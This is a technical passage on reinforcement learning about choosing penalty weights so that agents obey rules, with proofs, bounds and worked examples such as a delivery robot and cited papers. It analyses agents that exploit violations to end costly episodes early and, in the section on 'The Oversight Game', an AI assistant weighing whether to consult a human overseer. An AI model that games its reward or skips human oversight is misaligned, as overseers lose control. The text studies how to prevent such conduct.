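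A duty to maintain something until a deadline has its own reset. After a violation, the automaton returns to the state just before the lapse, so the bolt penalizes every step of the lapse. Suppose a robot must keep its warning light on from the moment it enters an aisle until it leaves. If the light goes off for three steps, the robot receives three penalties. If the automaton returned to its start state instead, it could not detect another violation until the robot entered an aisle again, and the second and third dark steps would go unpenalized.

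Exceptions to a rule bring positive rewards back into the normative bolt. In one of their 2024 case studies, Neufeld and colleagues penalize the merchant 100 for cutting wood and reward it 100 for cutting wood while it has none, so the first log carries no net penalty. The two amounts must match. With the reward still at 100, raising the penalty to 150 would leave a net penalty of 50 on the permitted log, and lowering it to 80 would let the merchant gain 20 each time it used the exception.

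### Violation as a way out

If the episode ends at the violation, as in the founders' training runs, the shortcut is worth −0.81·C and the legal route 0.387·G, so the robot stays out of the zone even without a charge. This protection is weaker when less reward is still to come. A merchant whose run ended at the felling would keep 50 for the ore and 50 for the wood but sell neither, for a value of 73.3 at γ = 0.9. Obeying is worth 75.4, so the merchant would still obey without a charge, by a margin of about 2 points.

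An agent has a reason to end the run when its expected future return is negative. If it receives −1 at every step and the run would otherwise never end, its expected discounted return is −1/(1−γ), which is −100 at γ = 0.99. If a violation ends the run, an agent that violates at once receives only the −1 for the current step and the violation penalty, so violating is better whenever the penalty is below 99. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' agent had the same incentive on a smaller scale when it walked into the unsafe state to avoid a longer walk to its goal.

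With a cost of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the delivery robot's legal route is worth 0.387·G − 6.51, where G is the delivery fee. Driving into the zone at step 3 ends the run at a value of −2.71 − 0.81·C, where C is the penalty. At a fee of 10, the robot delivers even if C is zero. At a fee of 5, it drives into the zone to end the run early unless C is more than 2.30. A higher fee therefore reduces the penalty needed to stop a robot from using the zone as an exit, but increases the penalty needed to stop one from cutting through the zone to deliver sooner. During training, the robot is more likely to use the zone as an exit than these values suggest, because until it finds the customer it has experienced only the costs.

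A designer can guard against this by making the penalty for a violation larger than the total of the later penalties it would let the agent avoid. The Pac-Man game in which Neufeld and colleagues test their bolts meets this condition, though its penalties come from the game and not the bolt. Pac-Man loses 1 point per step and 500 when a ghost eats it, which ends the game. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the step penalties it could avoid by dying total less than 100, well below the 500 it would lose.

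If a violation ends the episode in training but not in deployment, even a large enough penalty won't teach the agent how to act after a violation, because it never experiences the steps that follow. A delivery robot that someone pushes into the forbidden zone on its first day at work would not have learned how to get out.

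## Whether a finite weight can equal a hard constraint

A large enough gain in task reward can outweigh any finite penalty, but in an environment with finitely many states and actions the possible gains are limited, so a large enough penalty makes every optimal policy comply with the constraint. This guarantee can fail when the agent has infinitely many actions. It also doesn't cover environments where every policy risks a violation, or rules that permit a few violations but not many.

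### Why one weight is enough in a finite environment

Under the normative bolt, the value of a policy is v_task − C·D. Plotted against C, this is a line that falls at rate D. A compliant policy has D = 0, so its line is flat. Let v_c be the value of the best compliant policy. A violating policy's line eventually drops below v_c, and the C at which it crosses v_c is that policy's break-even weight. If there are only finitely many distinct lines, there is a largest break-even weight, and at every C above it the best compliant policy has the highest value.

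An agent has infinitely many policies, since it may act at random or take its whole history into account. But in a finite MDP with discounting, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. A product MDP with 20 states and four actions in each has 4²⁰ deterministic policies, or about 1.1 trillion, which is a finite number. So the following maximum exists:

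C̄ = max [ v_task(ρ) − v_c ] / D(ρ), over all deterministic policies ρ with D(ρ) > 0

The best compliant policy can be deterministic too. We can first delete from the product MDP every action that might cause a violation, then repeatedly delete every action that might lead to a state with no actions left, until there are no more such actions. The compliant policies are exactly those that use only the remaining actions. The remaining MDP is finite, so it has a deterministic optimal policy, whose value is v_c.

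If C is positive and larger than C̄, every violating deterministic policy is worth less than v_c. Since some deterministic policy is optimal, it must be compliant, and the highest possible summed value is v_c.

The remaining policies act at random. Suppose one of them were optimal and sometimes broke the rule. Every action it took would have to be optimal in that state. The shortest sequence of optimal actions that can lead from the start to a violation never passes through the same state twice, so a deterministic policy could take those actions in those states and optimal actions everywhere else. That policy would be optimal and would sometimes break the rule, which is impossible when C is above C̄.

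So every optimal policy is compliant. Because compliant policies incur no charge, the optimal ones also earn the most task reward possible under the rule. The agent behaves as if the forbidden actions did not exist, and raising C further doesn't change its behaviour. If C is positive but below C̄, the policy with the largest ratio has a higher value than any compliant one. C̄ is therefore the exact threshold for a sufficient weight.

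The policy that sets C̄ may not be the one the designer has in mind. Suppose the delivery robot can take either the shortcut through the zone or a route along its edge, where it slips inside once in a hundred runs. At G = 10 and γ = 0.9, the break-even weights were 2.51 for the shortcut and about 251 for the edge route. A designer who considers only the shortcut might choose C = 5. The robot then avoids the shortcut but takes the edge route, which is worth 5.86, instead of the legal route, which is worth 3.87.

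The proof assumes that the bolt adds no reward to a compliant run, so it doesn't extend to the bolt that gives a reward of r at every legal step, which can make the robot prefer idling to delivering.

### The same result for continuous systems

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar theorem for controllers of physical systems, whose states and actions may be continuous. Some states count as failures. The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one controller can avoid failure forever. Outside the kernel, the system may not have failed yet, but it can no longer avoid failure. For example, a robot that has rolled off a shelf is intact until it hits the floor.

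The designer subtracts a penalty p at the moment of failure. According to the theorem, there is a finite p* such that, for every p above it, all optimal controllers avoid failure from every state in the kernel, and they collect as much reward as any safe controller can. The theorem has these assumptions:

- The dynamics are deterministic, so the present state and action fix the next state.
- The reward has an upper and a lower limit.
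- Failure is final. The system enters a state that it never leaves, and the run is effectively over.
- The system starts inside the viability kernel.
- An optimal controller exists for the penalised reward, so that no endless series of ever better controllers takes its place.
- Once failure has become unavoidable, it comes within a fixed time T_f, whatever the controller does.

Under these assumptions, a finite penalty can still work when the violation lies far in the future. A controller that leaves the kernel at step t was in viable states until then, so a safe controller could have followed the same path and earned the same reward up to that point. Discounting over the first t steps shrinks the later gain from leaving and the penalty for failing by the same factor. The gain is bounded because the reward is bounded. The penalty comes within T_f steps of leaving, so discounting back to step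 t leaves at least a fraction γ^(T_f) of it, and a large enough p outweighs the gain.

The required penalty can still be very large. Massiani and colleagues calculate it for a robot on a shelf in continuous time. The robot loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end, gains 1 per second while it is falling, and breaks when it lands. A reward t seconds away is multiplied by e^(−t). If the shelf has length 1 and the robot moves at 0.2 per second, the penalty for breaking must exceed 4.4 for a one-second fall, 39 for a three-second fall, and 295 for a five-second fall.

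A carelessly designed task reward also raises the required penalty. In their simulation of a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, the discount factor γ is 0.6. If the satellite earns its reward only for reaching the right orbit, any positive penalty is enough. If it earns 1 whenever it is near the right height, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be 111, because satellites passing the right height on their way to a crash also earn the reward.

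Bolts that reset after a violation don't meet the assumption that failure is final, because the robot can leave the zone and keep earning reward. Massiani and colleagues remark that a higher p* covers such cases, since discounting also limits what the agent can earn afterwards, but they leave the derivation to the reader. They also leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the controller or the values. In theory no penalty above p* is too large, but they warn that in practice a very large one can hamper exploration and cause numerical trouble, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

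### Environments with no common weight, or none at all

Every finite environment with a compliant policy has its own C̄, but no single weight works for all of them. Keeping the robot off the edge of the zone takes a penalty of more than 2.51/p, where p is the probability that it slips. Whatever penalty a regulator writes into the rule, the robot will use the edge on a warehouse floor where p is small enough. To set a large enough penalty, the regulator needs to know something about the environment, such as the smallest probability with which anything can go wrong.

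If the agent has infinitely many actions, one environment can contain all of these risks at once. Suppose the agent makes a single choice. Action 0 is safe and gains nothing. Action n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, gains 1/n and violates the rule with probability 1/n². The summed value of action n is

1/n − C/n²

which is largest at n = 2C, where it equals 1/(4C). That is more than the 0 that the safe action is worth. So the agent violates the rule at every C, with probability 1/(4C²) when 2C is a whole number and about that otherwise:

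| Charge C | Best action | Expected gain | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 200 | 0.005 | 0.0025% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.0005 | 0.000025% |

The break-even weight of action n is n, so there is no largest one. As n grows, the slopes of the lines approach zero and their crossing points go to infinity. Raising the weight makes violations rarer, but no finite weight eliminates them. A real robot may face a similar choice when it sets its speed, if a small speed increase x saves time in proportion to x and raises the risk of a slip only in proportion to x².

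This example meets every assumption of Massiani and colleagues' theorem except the first, that the dynamics are deterministic. The gains have a limit, a safe action exists, a best action exists at each C, and a violation comes at once and can end the run. But whether a violation occurs is random. With deterministic dynamics, an action either leads to a failure or doesn't, so an agent can't make failure less and less likely.

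The agent could still delay a failure for longer and longer. Suppose action n earns γ^(n/2) immediately and leads to a certain violation n steps later. The penalty is then discounted to γⁿ·C, and with x = γ^(n/2) the value is x − C·x², the same expression as before. At every C large enough for the delay to matter, the agent again chooses an action that is certain to break the rule eventually. The dynamics here are deterministic, and the limit T_f on the time to failure excludes the example.

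An infinite penalty deals with both examples, because any chance of losing an infinite amount makes an action worse than the safe one. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues that sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent has broken its constraint, aiming to satisfy the constraint with probability one. The 2026 paper itself uses a bounded reward because its proofs need bounded values. If every policy has some chance of a violation, an infinite penalty makes every policy worth minus infinity, and the agent has no reason to prefer a small risk to a large one.

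### When every policy risks a violation

With a finite weight, the agent can still compare policies that all carry some risk of violation. The proof above also covers this case if we replace zero with the smallest discounted violation count that any policy achieves. In a finite environment, then, any weight above some finite threshold has the same effect as giving the discounted count strict priority. The optimal policies are those with the most task reward among the policies with the smallest count.

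But the discounted count isn't the probability of a violation. Suppose the robot must choose between two places to wait in a run that never ends. At the first, it has a 0.1% chance of sliding into the zone at step 1 and is safe afterwards. At the second, it is certain to slide in at step 101. At γ = 0.9, the first option has a discounted count of 0.001 and the second 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. If the task reward is the same for both, the robot chooses the certain violation at every positive C.

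A larger penalty can even increase the violation rate. Suppose the first place gives 1 more in task reward. The robot then chooses it as long as C is below about 1,027, and breaks the rule in one run out of a thousand. Above 1,027, the penalty on the difference between the two counts exceeds the extra reward, so the robot chooses the second place and breaks the rule in every run. A designer who doubled the penalty from 600 to 1,200 after seeing a violation would raise the violation rate from 0.1% to 100%.

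The discounted count D can be read as a probability when a run contains at most one violation. If the run ended with probability 1 − γ after every step, it would reach step t with probability γ^(t−1), and D would be the probability that the agent breaks the rule before the run ends. Such a run would last 1/(1−γ) steps on average, or ten steps at γ = 0.9. An agent with this discount factor acts as though it will almost certainly have stopped by step 101.

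If the bolt penalizes the robot at every step in the zone, then even without discounting, D measures the expected number of violations rather than the probability of one. Suppose one route has a 5% chance of a single step in the zone, and another has a 1% chance of getting stuck there for ten steps. The expected numbers are 0.05 and 0.1, so a robot with a high γ and a large C takes the first route, although it is five times as likely to break the rule that way. The designer may want this, but if only the first violation matters, the bolt should penalize only that one.

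The theorem of Massiani and colleagues does not cover these cases, because it applies to systems that start where they can avoid failure forever. They point out that with noise there may be no such starting point. They write that their definition of safety is then unsuitable, and they expect that penalising failure would harm the resulting controllers.

### Fixing the discount factor before the weight

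A higher discount factor corrects the robot's choice between the two places to wait. At γ = 0.99, the certain violation at step 101 has a count of 0.366, while the small early risk has a count of 0.001. The order changes at γ ≈ 0.933, where γ¹⁰⁰ equals 0.001. In a finite environment in which each run counts at most one violation, a high enough γ always puts the policies in the right order, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and the count of each approaches its probability of a violation as γ approaches 1. But the γ required depends on the environment. If the certain violation came at step 10,001, the robot would need a γ above 0.9993.

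But a higher γ also makes lasting gains more valuable, as it did with the faster motor. Suppose that the second place, with the certain violation, is now the more profitable one and earns an extra 1 at every step of the endless run. The charge must outweigh that gain of 1/(1−γ):

| γ | Count for the certain violation at step 101 | Count for a 0.1% chance at step 1 | Charge needed to make the robot take the 0.1% chance |
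|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 0.001 | no charge is enough |
| 0.95 | 0.0059 | 0.001 | 4,065 |
| 0.99 | 0.366 | 0.001 | 274 |
| 0.999 | 0.905 | 0.001 | 1,106 |

When γ is just above 0.933, the charge has to be very large because the two counts are almost equal. As γ increases, the charge falls to a minimum near 0.99 and then rises roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ).

The designer should therefore choose γ first, according to how long the rule has to hold, and then find a sufficient weight C for that γ. A weight of 300 that is sufficient at γ = 0.99 becomes too small if the designer then raises γ to 0.999 so that the agent will plan further ahead. As γ approaches 1 with C fixed, the value of a lasting gain grows without limit, while the penalty for a single violation never counts for more than C. Increasing C at a fixed γ makes the agent minimise the discounted count of violations for that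 γ, which may be the wrong count.

If every run has a known maximum length, the designer can avoid the problem by not discounting. The product MDP's state must then include the current step number, and the finite proof still works with γ = 1.

### Rules for runs that never end

For endless runs, *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no choice of rewards avoids the difficulty for all transition probabilities. It considers reward machines, which are automata that give rewards as they read a run, much as restraining bolts do. The aim is to maximise the probability of satisfying a rule, with no competing task reward. The theorem covers rules of the form "eventually reach the goal". In some environments with given states and actions, whatever machine and discount factor are chosen, there are transition probabilities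 for which the policy with the highest discounted reward is not the one most likely to satisfy the rule.

In their proof, one action reaches the goal at once with a probability slightly below 1, and the other reaches it with certainty but after a very long time. Any discounted reward depends mostly on the first steps, so it favours the quick action. They write that the proof is easy to modify for safety rules such as "never enter the zone", and the robot's two places to wait show how. For the first hundred steps, a run that is certain to violate the rule later is identical to a run that never will. Their discounted rewards can differ only because of later steps, which contribute almost nothing if the violation is late enough.

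Alur and colleagues also restate other researchers' more positive results on the dependence on γ. For each environment and each formula of LTL, the logic for endless runs, there is a discount factor above which a suitable translation into rewards picks out the right policies. But this threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learning agent doesn't know in advance. For a related parameter in one such translation, they say that people in practice simply pick a large value.

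Another option is to maximise the undiscounted average reward per step over an infinite run. For safety rules this works in every environment. If the automaton gives a reward of 1 at each step while the rule holds and 0 forever after a violation, the expected long-run average equals the probability that the agent never breaks the rule. If the designer adds a task reward, the bolt must change from giving a single penalty to withholding reward at every step after a violation, because a single penalty, however large, does not affect the average over an infinite run. A one-off reward for a delivery would not affect it either.

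Alur and colleagues prove that, for some LTL rules, no single machine that reads only the facts in the rule can translate it into average rewards in all environments. One such rule is "visit the charging station again and again, without end". They left open whether a machine designed for a particular environment's states and actions could do it. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) presents a translation to average rewards that preserves the optimal policies for LTL and for the wider class of ω-regular rules, the rules that a finite automaton can check on endless runs.

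Even with the right reward, an agent may not be able to learn the right policy. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) considers algorithms that guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of trials that can be calculated without knowing the transition probabilities. It proves that this guarantee is possible only for rules that can always be decided within some fixed number of steps, which includes "stay out of the zone for 100 steps" but not "never enter the zone".

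Their reason is that a rare event may not occur during learning. In their example, an agent waits in a state with two actions. One leads to a safe place and the other to a forbidden place, each with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. Until the agent has seen one of these moves, it can only guess which action is which. To be 90% sure of learning the right one, it needs at least 1,609 trials if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. In experiments with several existing algorithms, Yang and colleagues found that the number of trials needed rose steeply as p fell.

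This result is about learning, and it would hold even if the designer knew the perfect weight. It also suggests why discounting is so common. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the discounted versions of these rules are learnable at any fixed setting. A discounted agent can ignore most of the future, including the rare events that would take longest to discover.

A tiny error in the model can also change which policy is best for a safety rule on endless runs. Suppose the robot can park next to the zone. If the spot is level, the robot can stay there forever without breaking the rule. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of rolling into the zone at each step, it is certain to roll in eventually. It would then be better off in a second spot where it has a 99% chance of breaking the rule immediately but is safe forever if it doesn't. Alur and colleagues use a reversal like this to prove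 that, for safety rules, no translation of the kind they study can both produce discounted rewards and guarantee that an agent nearly optimal for those rewards is nearly optimal for the rule.

The slope barely changes the discounted count, which rises from 0 to about 0.0001 at γ = 0.99. But it makes parking in that spot a violating policy, so a designer who wants a hard constraint must account for it. If parking there gains 1 in task reward, the break-even weight is about 10,000, whereas the weight computed from a model with a level floor might be 5.

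### When the rule permits some violations

Some rules allow a certain number of violations. For example, the warehouse owner might accept that the robot crosses the zone in one run out of ten. Such problems are studied as constrained MDPs, which have several reward functions. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that one function sets the objective and the others restrict what policies can do. It also argues that most problems seem easiest to specify with more than one objective.

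With G = 10 and γ = 0.9, the shortcut is worth 5.90 to the robot and the legal route 3.87. The best policy under the owner's rule is to take the shortcut with probability 0.1, which is worth 4.08 on average. Now let the bolt charge C for each violation. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability θ, its summed value is

3.87 + θ·(2.03 − 0.81·C)

If C is below 2.51, the bracket is positive and the robot always takes the shortcut, while above 2.51 it never does. At exactly 2.51 the bracket is zero, and every θ is equally good. The policy the owner wants, which takes the shortcut in one run in ten, is then optimal, but so are always taking it and never taking it, so no value of C makes the robot prefer the owner's policy.

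This happens whenever the best permitted policy has to act at random. Every finite MDP with a single discounted reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so no weight can make a random policy the only optimal one. Massiani and colleagues give a two-action example with a permitted discounted risk of 0.01 and γ = 0.1. The best permitted policy takes the failing action with probability 0.1. It is optimal only at a penalty of 10, where every other policy is optimal too.

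This is consistent with strong duality, a theorem about constrained MDPs. The theorem states that at the right weight, the best value of the summed reward, corrected for the permitted violations, equals the best value under the constraint. In the robot's case, the summed value at C = 2.51 is 3.87, and adding back the penalty for the permitted violations, 0.1 × 0.81 × 2.51, gives 4.08, which is the best value under the constraint. But a learner needs a policy, and the theorem doesn't rule out ties at that weight between policies that satisfy the constraint and policies that violate it. Massiani and colleagues contrast this with a rule that permits no violations, where a large enough penalty makes every optimal policy safe.

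Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that the problem also arises in an ordinary monitoring task. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and should spend as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base.

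The agent earns 1 per step at the base, and the designer chooses a weight for time in each region. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half of its time there. If one region's weight is above both 1 and the other region's weight, the agent moves there and never leaves. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy is optimal. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step would spend a third of its time in each place, as required, but no weights make it prefer this policy.

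An agent with a memory doesn't need the coin. It could spend two steps in the first region, one at the base, two in the second region and one at the base, and then repeat. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues provide the memory by adding the weights to the state the agent sees and letting them change while it works. During training, the agent learns the best behaviour for many different weights. After training, the weight for a requirement rises while the agent falls short of it and drops when the agent exceeds it.

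The delivery robot shows how this works for a permitted violation rate. Let the charge start at 0, rise by 0.9 after each run with a violation, and fall by 0.1 after each run without one. The robot takes the shortcut whenever the charge is below 2.51. It breaks the rule in runs 1, 2 and 3, when the charge is 0, 0.9 and 1.8. The charge then reaches 2.7, so the robot obeys for two runs. By run 6 the charge has fallen to 2.5, and the robot takes the shortcut again, which raises the charge to 3.4. From then on, it repeatedly obeys for nine runs and breaks the rule in the tenth, as the owner permits. The early violations bring the total to 13 in the first 100 runs, but the long-run rate is 10%.

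Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that their method meets the requirements in the long-run average with probability one, and that its reward comes within a fixed distance of the best possible. Changing the weights in smaller steps reduces this distance. They emphasise that the learner can't stop learning at some point and keep its current policy. In their simulation of the monitoring task, the agent's policy in a region jumped between always leaving and always staying. Neither policy is right, but on average the agent spent exactly a third of its time in the region.

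The proof assumes that some policy does better than the requirement by a fixed margin. This holds for a robot that may break the rule in 10% of its runs but is able to never break it. There is no margin if the robot must never break the rule, because no policy can have fewer than zero violations. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover hard constraints, although a fixed weight above C̄ is enough for them in a finite environment.

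## Setting a weight from bounds on the reward

A designer needs every transition probability in the product MDP to find the exact threshold C̄, but can calculate a weight that is certain to be sufficient from the lowest and highest task rewards possible at any step (r_min and r_max), the discount factor, and a maximum delay H. H is the largest possible number of steps from the fatal choice, which makes a violation unavoidable, to the penalty for that violation. To do this, the designer compares the most task reward a violating agent could earn with the least a compliant agent could earn.

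### A single charge

Assume for now that the dynamics are deterministic and that the agent could still comply when it makes the fatal choice. Rewards from before that choice don't matter, because a compliant agent could have collected them too. Counting from the choice, a violating agent earns at most r_max at every step and pays C no more than H steps later, so its value is at most

r_max/(1−γ) − γ^H·C

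A compliant agent earns at least r_min at every step, which is worth r_min/(1−γ). Compliance is therefore certain to be better if

C > (r_max − r_min) / ((1−γ)·γ^H)

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, this is 100/0.904, or about 111.

This bound cannot be much lower without further information, because some environments come close to the worst case. For the robot whose faster motor earns an extra Δ per step, the break-even weight at γ = 0.9 was 9Δ, and the bound with H = 0 is 10Δ.

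Sometimes H can be worked out from physics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, by Garrett Thomas, Yuping Luo and Tengyu Ma, gives the example of a car heading for a pedestrian. If the car is already too close to stop, the collision will happen within the time it needs to brake to a standstill. If the car makes ten decisions a second and needs four seconds to stop, H is about 40, which raises the bound by about half at γ = 0.99.

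### A charge at every step

Thomas and colleagues derive a second bound, for violations that the agent can't undo. In their setup, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there forever and receives −C at every step instead of its task reward. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly replaces the task reward with a fixed penalty when an automaton enters a violating state.

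The violating agent now earns at most r_max for H steps and −C from then on:

r_max·(1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)) − C·(γ^H + γ^(H+1) + …) = [ r_max·(1 − γ^H) − C·γ^H ] / (1−γ)

The compliant agent's value is still at least r_min/(1−γ). Multiplying both values by 1−γ gives the condition r_min > r_max − γ^H·(r_max + C), and so

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

The factor 1/(1−γ) has cancelled, as it did for the payment at every step. A restraining bolt adds its charge to the task reward and doesn't replace it. If the agent goes on earning task reward after the violation, the last term drops out and the bound is (r_max − r_min)/γ^H. For task rewards between 0 and 1, the three bounds are:

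| γ | H | Charge at every step, task reward stops | Charge at every step, task reward continues | Single charge, task reward continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 111 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 746 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 193 | 194 | 1,940 |

The first of these bounds depends on the level of the rewards as well as their range. At γ = 0.99 and H = 10, it is 0.11 for rewards between 0 and 1 but 1.11 for rewards between −1 and 0, because an agent with negative rewards loses nothing when the rewards stop. For rewards between 9 and 10 the bound is negative, and the lost reward deters the agent without any penalty. Alcaraz points out the same problem with multiplying the reward by zero at a violation, which would increase a negative reward.

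The published lemma is off by one step. Thomas and colleagues define H from the first state in which the violation is unavoidable, but their proof counts it from the choice that leads to that state. Suppose a robot earns 1 for stepping onto a slope and 1 for then sliding into the zone, where it stays, while a compliant robot earns nothing. By their definition H is 1, and at γ = 0.9 their formula gives a charge above 0.11. But the first charge comes two steps after the choice, so the charge must exceed 0.23. The formula is correct if H counts from the choice, as it does here.

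Thomas and colleagues used the formula, with γ = 0.99, to train four simulated robots. The robots earned reward for moving forward, and a violation meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. The algorithm learned a model of each robot's movements, used it to simulate short continuations of the robot's experience, and recalculated C after every episode from the lowest and highest rewards so far. Over five runs per method, it earned about as much reward as four methods that learned without a model, or more, and had a fraction of their violations. With C set to zero, the same kind of algorithm learned about as fast but violated the constraints more often.

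This is good evidence for penalising violations, but it provides little evidence about the formula, because nobody measured the smallest C that would have worked. The true delay was also unknown. Thomas and colleagues tried imagining 5 and 10 steps ahead and kept 10 because it did slightly better. Estimating r_max from experience is also risky, because the penalty will be too small when the agent first meets its highest reward.

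*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) keeps the assumption about the delay and uses it to bound the weight of a safety critic, a learned estimate of danger that is part of the reward.

### Violations that are only probable

Now suppose that the fatal choice leads to a violation within H steps with a probability of at least q, whatever the agent does afterwards. The expected charge is then at least q·γ^H·C, and the single-charge bound becomes

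C > (r_max − r_min) / ((1−γ)·q·γ^H)

With q = 0.01, the bound of 111 grows to about 11,060. The designer has to use the smallest q of any forbidden choice in the environment.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which even safe actions carry some risk, up to p. Unsafe actions carry a risk of at least p, and cause a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for C divides by q·γ^H − p. But they remark that q can't exceed p, so the divisor is negative and no positive C satisfies their condition. The argument works only if every unsafe action is clearly riskier than the safe ones.

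Overman and Bayati (2025) assume such a gap in *The Oversight Game*. At each step, an AI agent decides whether to act alone or ask, and a human decides at the same time whether to trust or oversee. The human can correct the agent's action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Both receive the same reward, with no task component. They lose c_ask when the agent asks, c_over when the human oversees, and λ when the agent carries out an unsafe action.

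A joint policy is safe if it has zero probability of ever carrying out an unsafe action from the start state. The margin η is a positive number such that every joint policy that isn't safe violates the rule at least once with a probability of η or more. Theorem 5 states that every optimal joint policy is safe if

λ > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1−γ)·η)

In the proof, a safe policy loses at most c_ask + c_over at each step, so its value is at least −(c_ask + c_over)/(1−γ). They write that an unsafe policy has value at most −λ·η. This gives the single-charge bound with H = 0 and q = η, where the consultation costs replace the task reward.

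The second line does not account for discounting. Suppose γ is 0.9, both costs are 0.1, and one consultation at the start prevents a violation that is otherwise certain 30 steps later. Then η is 1 and the theorem's lower bound on λ is 2. But at λ = 3 the discounted penalty for the violation is only 3·0.9³⁰, or 0.13, which is less than the 0.2 for the consultation, so the best policy violates the rule. The theorem holds if η is instead the smallest discounted violation count of any unsafe policy. In this example that count is 0.042 and the bound rises to 47, although a λ of 4.8 would be enough.

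One of Overman and Bayati's test scenarios shows how to calculate η. A user asks an AI assistant to give everyone invited to a party access to a smart lock. The assistant might admit the wrong guests, or it might leave the access open for too long because the user gave no end time. If it doesn't consult the human, it makes the first mistake with probability 0.8 and the second with 0.75. Consulting the human removes the risk at that step, but consulting about the guest list also stops the task in 30% of runs.

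| Where the assistant consults | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| At both points | 0 |
| Only on the guest list | 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 |
| Only on the end time | 0.8 |
| Nowhere | 1 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.95 |

So η is 0.525. Each consultation reduces the reward by 6, and at γ = 0.99 the theorem requires a penalty above 1,143. Since a run has at most about ten steps, a designer can replace 1/(1−γ) with 10, which lowers the bound to 114. The smallest penalty that works is far lower. Without discounting, consulting at both points reduces the reward by 6 + 0.7 × 6 = 10.2 on average, and consulting only on the guest list reduces it by 6 + 0.525·λ. Any λ above 8 therefore makes consulting at both points the best policy. The theorem leaves out the scenario's rewards for finishing the task, which raise this threshold to 13 or 14. The penalty in the experiment was 40.

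### Why the margin is seldom known

The smart-lock calculation was possible because the scenario specifies every probability. In an ordinary environment, a designer would have to find the least risky of all unsafe policies, including ones that no agent has tried. Overman and Bayati's other test is a grid with lava, where oversight replaces the agent's move with a random safe one. They set the penalty λ to 50, with a consultation cost of 0.2 and a further cost of 0.05 per step. At γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed 25/η by the theorem's argument, so 50 is enough only if η is more than one half.

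But a policy might consult everywhere except at one remote cell beside the lava. If the agent reaches that cell only when five random corrections in a row go the same way, each with probability one quarter, η is at most about 0.001 and the bound is at least 25,600. The players still learned to avoid every violation within 2,500 rounds of training, according to averages over 50 test runs. However, a policy that violated the rule in 2% of runs would show no violations in 50 runs about 36% of the time.

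If policies may act at random, there is often no positive margin η that covers every unsafe policy. For example, an assistant that consults on the end time in 99% of runs violates the rule about half as often as one that consults in 98%, and as the rate approaches 100%, the violation probability approaches zero without reaching it. The theorem needs η only for deterministic policies, and in a finite environment these have a smallest nonzero violation probability.

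That repair doesn't help with agents whose training rewards randomness, as many deep learning methods do to encourage exploration. For these agents, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that a large enough finite penalty brings the risk below any chosen level δ, though not to zero.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues face the same difficulty in tasks without discounting. Their penalty is

(r_max − r_min) · (diameter / controllability)

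The diameter, the longest expected time any policy takes to finish a run, replaces 1/(1−γ). Controllability, their measure of how much a change of policy matters for safety, replaces η. They acknowledge that these quantities are hard to estimate from experience because they depend on every policy in every state, so their algorithm uses value estimates instead.

They also present the formula as the exact threshold, but it gives a higher value in their own example of an agent with unreliable moves. At a failure probability of 0.25, the formula gives a penalty of 4, while the true threshold is 2.33. At 0.45, the formula gives 20 and the true threshold is 2.82.

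### When the order of magnitude is enough

De Giacomo and colleagues advised that the bolt needs to know only the order of magnitude of the agent's rewards. The bounds show when that is right. If the task never ends, the bolt pays at every step while the rule holds, and any violation is certain and registers almost at once, the payment has to exceed r_max − r_min and little more. Their bolt does pay at every step, so the advice suits it under those conditions. But the same task rewards call for very different weights when the conditions change:

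| Task rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 | Sufficient weight |
|---|---|
| Payment at every step, violation registers at once | 1 |
| Payment at every step, violation registers after 200 steps | 7.5 |
| Single charge, violation registers at once | 100 |
| Single charge, violation registers after 10 steps | 111 |
| Single charge, violation follows within 10 steps with probability 0.01 | 11,060 |

The order of magnitude of the task reward can also suggest too large a weight. If an agent always receives between 1,000 and 1,001 per step in an endless task, only the difference of 1 matters, and a constraint reward of 1,000 would be far larger than necessary.

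*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) recommends choosing the penalty weight from the scale of the reward and the order of magnitude of the constraint's cost. In its experiments, a smaller cost for stepping into a hole required a larger weight to give similar results. This agrees with the formulas, in which only the product of the weight and the cost affects the agent, but it doesn't test the effect of a delay or a rare violation.

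*CSPO* (2026) notes that penalty methods often need large or problem-dependent weights, and that a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess cost, generally enforces the constraint exactly only as the weight grows without limit. The bounds in this section therefore apply to a penalty proportional to the number of violations, not to the square of that number.

### What the bound gives for the delivery robot

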